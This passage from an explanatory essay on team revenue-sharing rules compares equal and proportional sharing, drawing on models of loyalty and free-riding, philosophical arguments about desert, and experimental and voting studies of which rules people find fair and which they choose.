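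Members again have a reason to leave, because a fisher who works alone keeps her whole catch while the others still hold back. In the example, the four partnerships stay together only if a lone fisher needs at least 2.6 hours to do what a partner does in one hour. Partnerships should therefore last where boats need one another, for instance to find shoals, or where the group can keep former members off the fishing ground.

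"Efficient" here means best for the members, which may not be best for anyone else. Heintzelman and colleagues use these figures for an industry whose price falls as its output grows. In that industry, the 64 is a monopoly profit, which the firms reach by sharing revenue so that no partner wants to produce more. Heintzelman and colleagues warn competition authorities that partnerships of lawyers, doctors or consultants could keep prices high in this way.

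### Loyalty

People may also contribute under equal sharing because they care about the team. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Yu and Pant (2026) model a loyal member as someone who values part of what her colleagues gain and finds work for the team less of a burden. Together, these effects raise effort under equal sharing.

In one example, a six-person team shares its output equally, and a very loyal member gives each colleague's payoff a weight of 0.72 relative to her own. An extra unit of output is then worth 4.6 times as much to her as her own sixth of it, and effort feels 27% less burdensome. Together, these make her incentive to work 6.3 times as strong as a selfish member's (4.6 divided by 0.73). A selfish member would need an incentive six times as strong to make the efficient choice, so this much loyalty is slightly more than enough to overcome free-riding.

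Yu and Pant compared low and high loyalty under 3,125 combinations of parameters. The median difference in effort was fifteenfold, but this result comes from a model, not from measurements of real teams. They also report that the model reproduces how contributions to the Apache web server, a volunteer software project, changed between 1995 and 2023. The project did not switch between sharing rules, so its history can't show to what extent loyalty would make up for equal sharing.

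Concern for teammates does not easily explain the results of Kugler and colleagues. In their second experiment, players would have contributed the observed 25.7 points under equal sharing if they had given each teammate's payoff a weight of about 0.37. That weight would have led them to contribute all 50 points under proportional sharing, where they actually contributed 32.7. Something else must have raised contributions under equal sharing, such as a wish to win or a belief that contributing about half was reasonable.

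Loyalty may also depend on the sharing rule, although Yu and Pant treat it as given. Kugler and colleagues cite earlier research in which cooperative rewards built more trust and commitment than competitive ones. If equal sharing makes members more loyal, calculations that assume their preferences stay the same will overstate how much this rule reduces effort.

A team can share more equally without losing much effort if it knows its members are loyal. If it is unsure, it can follow Moene's result and set the proportional weight equal to the output elasticity, provided that the elasticity is no higher than 1 and the members are fairly similar.

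## Which rule people find fair and which they choose

A sharing rule can keep a team together and give its members good incentives, yet still seem unfair to some of them. Members may disagree about fairness because they have different ideas of what people deserve, or because each favours the rule that pays her more.

### What members deserve

The moral case for proportional sharing is that people deserve what they add to the team's output, so equal shares take something from those who add more. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, trace the idea to Aristotle, who held that a division between two people is fair if both receive the same reward per unit of contribution.

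The argument is clearest under constant returns. If two people could produce 100 and 20 alone and produce 120 together, an equal split takes 40 from the first and gives it to the second. Under increasing returns, members' marginal contributions add up to more than the team's output, so the team can't pay each member everything they add.

Sen went further in "Just Deserts", a 1982 essay that Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014) quotes. He accepted that marginal product, the output gained from one more unit of a resource, helps people decide where to use more resources. But he denied that it shows how much of a joint product each resource produced. For example, if two people earn 100 by moving a piano that neither could lift alone, each person's marginal product is the whole 100, and nothing about the job shows that each produced half.

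Defenders of desert can reply that a team can estimate marginal contributions, for instance by seeing how output changes when a member is away, and then average them as the Shapley value does. For the piano movers, this gives 50 each. This answers the objection that contributions are unknowable, but it doesn't fully answer Sen, because the Shapley value splits the gain from each combination of members equally among them, and someone who preferred a different split would not be making a factual mistake.

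But Sen's objection applies to only part of the payoff. In the team of 10, 2, 2 and 2 with f(X) = X^1.5, only 23.9 of the total payoff of 64 depends on the members working together. The strong member could make 31.6 alone, but she gets 16 under equal sharing. The joint-production argument is a good reason to divide the 23.9 equally, but it does not justify taking part of her 31.6.

The luck argument does apply to that part. A person's ability depends on her genes, upbringing and teachers, none of which she earned. Even her stand-alone value depends on where she lives. Sen observed that an Indian barber may produce at least as much as a British one but will earn far less.

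Yet the luck argument supports proportional sharing, with hours worked as the measure of contribution. Suppose one member makes 10 an hour and another makes 5. If both work eight hours, they have made the same choice, so by this argument they should split the 120 equally. If the slower one works only four hours, they make 100 in total, and the faster one should get two thirds of it because she worked two thirds of the hours. The argument supports equal shares only if members work equally hard, or if willingness to work is also a matter of luck.

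Another argument for equal sharing is that members are equals whatever they contribute. Partners in a firm share its name, debts and decisions, and may feel that the profit belongs to them all equally. *Fairness and Fair Division* (2022) describes an influential account by the philosopher John Broome, in which fairness means satisfying people's claims proportionally. Equal sharing fits this account if claims come from membership, which is the same for everyone, and proportional sharing fits it if claims come from contribution.

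The membership argument has a problem when members choose whom to admit, because equal sharing can exclude the least able person. In the example with abilities of 10, 6, 5 and 1, the person with ability 1 is left out of the team and gets half of what she would get under proportional sharing.

### Three ideas of fairness among students

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, the economists Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) tested which of these ideas people act on. They gave each of 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner, about 50 dollars. A computer randomly assigned each student a rate of return that either doubled or quadrupled whatever they invested. Each student could invest up to 200 kroner in each of two games, played with different partners. After seeing what both partners had invested and earned, each student proposed how to divide their combined income.

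Suppose one student invests 200 at the high rate and makes 800, while her partner invests 100 at the low rate and makes 200. The table shows how each fairness ideal would divide the 1,000, and the percentage of students who held it.

| Fairness ideal | Student who made 800 | Student who made 200 | Students who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 500 | 500 | 43.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to investment | 667 | 333 | 38.1% |
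| Libertarian: what each produced | 800 | 200 | 18.4% |

More than half of the students favoured some kind of proportional sharing, but about two thirds of those wanted to reward the amount each student chose to invest and ignore the rate of return, which students did not choose. Equal sharing was the most popular single ideal, even though these students had produced separately and could see exactly what each had made, so Sen's joint-production argument would not apply to them.

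The percentages are estimates, because most students kept more for themselves than any of the three ideals would allow. On average, students offered their partner 27% of the total, and in 31% of cases they offered nothing. Cappelen and colleagues therefore inferred the ideals from how offers changed with investments and rates of return. The percentages changed by only a few points when they used other versions of their statistical model.

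In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Whether people accepted an inequality depended much more on its source than on the cost of reducing it. Countries differed mainly over whether inequality due to luck is fair. The meritocratic view, which accepts inequality due to performance but not luck, was most common in the West, but libertarian and egalitarian views had substantial support in many countries.

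Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. People in both countries accepted far more inequality when it came from merit rather than luck. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report that richer people within a country tend to be more meritocratic than poorer ones. If this holds inside teams, the members who earn the most will also be the most likely to think they deserve their larger share.

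Some people disagree about what is fair because they disagree about the facts. *Fairness Across the World* reports that people generally believe inequality comes more from luck than from merit. Two partners who both think pay should reward merit may still disagree about the sharing rule if one thinks the firm's best earner is skilled and the other thinks she inherited good clients.

### Observers who know what each subgroup could earn

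In these experiments, total income was the sum of what two people made. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2019) studied joint production at Brown University. They told people with no stake in the outcome what each pair in a group of three could earn without the third, then asked them to divide money among the three.

In one version, 85 participants read about three musicians who can play as a duo or a trio but not alone. The trio can earn $900. As a duo, the first and second can earn $800, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400.

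| Division of the $900 | First musician | Second musician | Third musician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Average of participants' choices | 374 | 296 | 231 |
| Shapley value | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| The only division in the core | 500 | 300 | 100 |

About a third of participants split the money equally. Across all the cases de Clippel and Rozen tried, the average choice was close to a mix of 61% Shapley value and 39% equal sharing. Participants also paid people who added nothing. When two musicians could earn $600 with or without a third, the third got $95 on average, and only 27% of participants gave him nothing.

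The division that observers found fair would break up the trio. On average, they gave the first two musicians $669 together, but the two could earn $800 as a duo. Even the Shapley value gives them only $700. The third musician could keep his partners only by accepting $100, less than half of what observers gave him.

In two other versions, observers divided real money among three recipients whose baskets of imaginary objects were worth something only in combination. The 89 observers in one version knew that the recipients had earned their objects in a quiz, while the 112 in the other knew that the objects had been assigned at random. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both versions.

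This is surprising, since merit matters so much in the studies by Almås and her colleagues. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that the observers may have treated the quiz results as luck, because they didn't know how hard the quiz was or how scores affected the value of the baskets. People may reward merit only when they can see it, and it is often hard to see in a team.

Nobody in the Brown study could earn anything alone. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) reports two online experiments in which players could. The 75 participants in one and 74 in the other divided 60 gold pieces among three players of a video game. They gave much more weight to what each player could earn alone than the Shapley value does.

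In one group of games, the Shapley value was always 25, 25 and 10, but the first player could earn a little more alone than the other two. Participants who departed from equal shares mostly favoured the first player and treated the other two alike, although the second contributed much more to a pair than the third did. Their divisions were closer to the rules that combine equal shares with stand-alone values than to the Shapley value, perhaps because stand-alone values are easier to understand. But equal shares were again popular, and at least 25 of the 75 participants chose them in every game of the first experiment. One participant explained that video-game players usually split their loot evenly.

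### How choosing partners can produce proportional shares

Debove and colleagues asked why people would have evolved to prefer proportional sharing. They simulated a population of 500 individuals, each with a productivity of 1 or 2. When two unattached individuals meet, one proposes how to divide what they would produce together, and the other accepts or refuses. If they agree, they work together until they separate at random. Individuals who gather more resources have more offspring. The offspring inherit their parents' offers and minimum demands, with occasional mutations, but not their productivity. In the first generation, everyone offers nothing and accepts anything.

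When finding a new partner is quick, individuals come to offer shares of the output in proportion to productivity. They offer 66% to partners who are twice as productive as they are, 33% to partners who are half as productive, and 50% to partners who are equally productive.

Each individual's share depends on what they could get with a different partner. Two productive individuals make 4 together, or 2 each, so neither has a reason to accept less than 2 from a weaker partner. A mixed pair makes 3, so the productive partner demands two thirds. The weaker partner gets the remaining 1, the same as with another weak partner.

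When finding a new partner takes a long time, offers stay low for thousands of generations. Whoever proposes the division keeps most of the output, even if the other partner produced more of it. So the difficulty of leaving favors the proposer here, rather than equal sharing, unless the team has agreed on a rule that binds her.

The result also depends on constant returns. Suppose people worked in pairs and produced X^1.5, where X is the sum of their contributions, and each strong member contributed 10 and each weak member 2. Two strong members would get 44.7 each. A strong and a weak member would produce only 41.6 in total, so the weak one could not attract a strong partner even by offering the whole output. Free choice of partners would then separate the strong from the weak instead of leading them to share proportionally.

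The simulations may explain why proportional sharing feels fair to many people, but they give no reason to think it is fair. If people feel entitled to what other partners would pay them, that feeling depends partly on who else is available.

### When each group votes on its own rule

Members often choose the sharing rule themselves. *Meritocracy, Egalitarianism and the Stability of Majoritarian Organizations* (Barberà, Beviá and Ponsatí, 2012) studies groups that form first and then vote on whether to share equally or proportionally. A group below a minimum size produces nothing. Any other group produces the sum of its members' productivities, so proportional sharing pays each member her own productivity.

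Members who are more productive than the group's average vote for proportional sharing, and those below the average vote for equal sharing. The group therefore shares proportionally if its median member, the one in the middle when members are ranked by productivity, is at least as productive as the average. Everyone can predict how each possible group would vote. If two groups would pay a person the same, she prefers the one with the higher average productivity, for instance because it has more prestige.

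Suppose five people have productivities of 100, 84, 84, 84 and 60, and a group needs at least three members. Only one productive group can exist at a time, and anyone left out earns nothing.

| Group | Average | Median | Pay after the vote | Who leaves to form a new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 84, 84 | 89.3 | 84 | Equal: 89.3 each | The 100, with the third 84 and the 60 |
| 100, 84, 60 | 81.3 | 84 | Proportional: 100, 84 and 60 | The 84, with the other two 84s |
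| 84, 84, 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 each under either rule | Two of the 84s, with the 100 |

The most productive person leaves the first group because she would earn 100 in another instead of 89.3. Her new partners join her because they were earning nothing. But the one with productivity 84 prefers to work with the other two people at 84, where his pay is the same and his colleagues are more productive on average. This leaves the most productive person without a group. She can offer two of the people at 84 an equal split that pays them 89.3 each, and the first group forms again.

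No other group ends the cycle. Any group that includes the most productive person and votes for proportional sharing, even the group of all five with its average of 82.4, has an average below 84, so the three people who produce 84 each leave it. The only other group in which she would share equally includes all three of them and pays 88 each, but she and two of them would do better without the third. If a group forms without her, two of its members who produce 84 leave to join her.

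The cycle arises because nobody can commit to a rule before the group forms. If every group had to share equally, or every group had to share proportionally, the group of 100, 84 and 84 would be stable because none of its members could find a better group. Barberà and colleagues note that fixing either rule in advance always gives a stable arrangement when the population divides evenly into groups of the minimum size. The most productive people then form one group, the next most productive form another, and so on.

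This cycle also depends on the preference for productive colleagues. Without it, all five could work together under proportional sharing, and nobody could gain by leaving. Even a very slight preference is enough to start the cycle. In the 2015 published version, Barberà and colleagues report that their findings persist in other variants of the model.

Voting can also produce stable groups that neither rule would produce if fixed in advance. Suppose groups need at least five members, and two people have a productivity of 100, seven have 75 and one has 45. In the only stable arrangement, one group has a 100, three 75s and the 45, and shares proportionally. The other has a 100 and four 75s, and shares equally.

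One of the two most productive people therefore earns 100 and the other only 80. The one earning 80 would like to join the proportional group, but her arrival would raise its average above 75, and the majority would then vote to share equally. The least productive person helps the one earning 100 by keeping the group's average low. So a strong member may want a weak colleague because of how the group will vote, even if the colleague adds little to output.

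### Votes that break up a team or reduce its output

In the team whose members contribute 10, 2, 2 and 2, the three weak members contribute less than the average of 4, so they gain from equal sharing and can outvote the strong member under majority voting. If they do, she leaves, and everyone ends up worse off than under proportional sharing. In the team whose members contribute 5, 5, 5 and 1, the three strong members vote for proportional sharing, and the team stays together.

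Weak members who look ahead would vote for the lowest proportional weight that keeps the strong member, rather than for equal shares. In the first team, that weight is just over 0.65. It depends on what she could earn elsewhere, and if they underestimate that, they will lose her.

Members can also vote for the wrong rule when nobody can leave. *On the endogenous determination of the degree of meritocracy in large cooperatives* (Torregrosa, 2018) studies a large cooperative whose members differ in wealth, which they can use either as labour for the cooperative or as leisure. They vote on the mix of equal and proportional sharing, then decide how much to work. If the median member has less wealth than the average, the majority puts less weight on proportional sharing than is best for the cooperative, and members work too little. If the median member has more than the average, the weight is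 too high and members work too much. The vote gives the best weight only when median and average wealth are equal.

Many organisations have a few very productive members and many ordinary ones, so the median member is less productive than the average. Torregrosa's result suggests that members of these organisations would vote for too much equality. A partnership can limit this risk by writing the sharing rule into its founding contract or by requiring more than a simple majority to change it.

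### Votes in the laboratory

In *Equality, Equity and Incentives* (2010), Balafoutas, Kocher and colleagues had 144 students play a team game in groups of three for fifteen rounds. Each round, one member received 5 tokens, one 10 and one 15, and each decided how many to contribute. The group's output was twice its total contribution, and the group divided it by a rule that mixed equal and proportional sharing. In half of the groups, members voted before each round on γ, the weight given to proportional sharing, and the median vote set it. Each of the other groups had to use the weights that a matching group had voted for.

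A member who contributes a token gets back 2/3 + (4/3)·γ, where γ is the weight on proportional sharing, so a selfish member contributes everything if γ is above 0.25 and nothing if it is below. If everyone contributes everything, the weak, middle and strong members earn 17, 20 and 23 when γ is 0.3, and 10, 20 and 30 when sharing is purely proportional (γ = 1). The weak member should therefore want a γ of about 0.3 and the strong member a γ of 1. The middle member earns 20 either way.

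| Member's tokens | Vote if selfish | Average vote, tokens earned in a quiz | Average vote, tokens assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 or less | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 10 | Anything from 0.3 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Votes mostly followed self-interest, but fairness also had an effect. Weak members asked for much less equality when the others had earned their tokens in a general knowledge quiz. Strong members voted for purely proportional sharing 87% of the time when they earned their tokens and 78% when they got them by luck. The weight that groups adopted averaged 0.79 with the quiz and 0.77 without it. Women voted for more equal sharing than men did, as in *Do Gender Preference Gaps Impact Policy Outcomes?*, another experiment in which small groups voted repeatedly on redistribution.

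Middle members voted for purely proportional sharing more often than for any other weight. In theory they had nothing to gain from it, but in practice they did, because their colleagues' contributions rose gradually with the weight instead of jumping from nothing to everything at 0.25. When the weight was between 0.3 and 0.6, members contributed between 64% and 80% of their tokens, depending on the version of the experiment. When it was 0.7 or higher, they contributed more than 90%.

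These groups had constant returns, equal numbers of strong and weak members, and a median member with the average number of tokens. Torregrosa's reasoning implies that voting works best in such groups. Balafoutas and colleagues expect that groups with a median below the average, such as those with endowments of 5, 8 and 15 tokens, would vote for more equal sharing.

### Whether unfairness itself drives people out or lowers effort

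Equal sharing gives a strong member less money and may also seem unfair to her, so it is hard to tell whether the money or the unfairness makes her leave or work less. The best evidence on effort comes from the groups in Balafoutas and colleagues' experiment that did not vote. Strong members contributed 79% of their tokens when they had earned them in the quiz and 87% when they had received them at random. They also contributed significantly less when the experimenters imposed the weight than when the group had voted for it, in the cases where tokens were earned and the weight was between 0.3 and 0.7.

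These strong members lost money by holding back tokens. At a weight of 0.5, each token a member contributed returned 1.33 to her, so keeping it cost her 0.33. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that strong members held back because they thought the rule unfair, and that they thought it less unfair when their own group had chosen it.

The effect of voting could also be due to selection, since groups that voted for low weights probably had strong members who didn't mind sharing. The groups that had to use the same weights weren't selected this way, so their strong members would have contributed less even if voting didn't affect anyone's sense of fairness.

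Unfair payoffs may also make some people work harder. Debove and colleagues describe psychological research in which people who receive more than they deserve feel uncomfortable and contribute more to try to restore the balance, while those who receive less than they deserve contribute less. Equal sharing might therefore lower the effort of strong members and raise that of weak ones. The team would probably still produce less, because strong members' effort usually matters more to output.

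The evidence on leaving is weaker, because nobody in these experiments could quit. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that a musician who thinks her pay unfair might refuse to join the trio or play half-heartedly, but they leave the question to future work. The closest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Balafoutas and colleagues note that people often reject low offers, so some will give up money to avoid a division they dislike. But they may reject offers to punish a greedy proposer, and a member of an equal-sharing team may have nobody to blame. In the garment factory, fast workers joined equal-sharing teams even though many lost pay.

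Records from real firms could not easily settle the question. A better offer may make a partner think her current pay is unfair, so a survey would find that dissatisfied partners leave more often even if they left only for the money.

An experiment could test whether people leave a team because they feel they have earned more, while keeping the money fixed. Everyone would take a quiz. In half of the teams the top scorer would get the strong position, and in the other half a lottery would decide who gets it. Every team would share equally and guarantee the strong member 23, and she could leave for 20, so someone who cares only about money would always stay. Researchers would compare top scorers who got the position through the quiz with top scorers who got it through the lottery. If 25% of the first group left and 10% of the second, the sense of having earned more would explain the difference.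 The study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

Researchers could test whether voting on a rule affects effort by having all members vote, then using a computer to choose at random whether to follow the vote or impose a rule. Some groups would get a rule by vote, and others would have the same rule imposed. Researchers could then compare members across these groups who had voted the same way, to tell whether people work harder because they chose the rule or because they already liked it.
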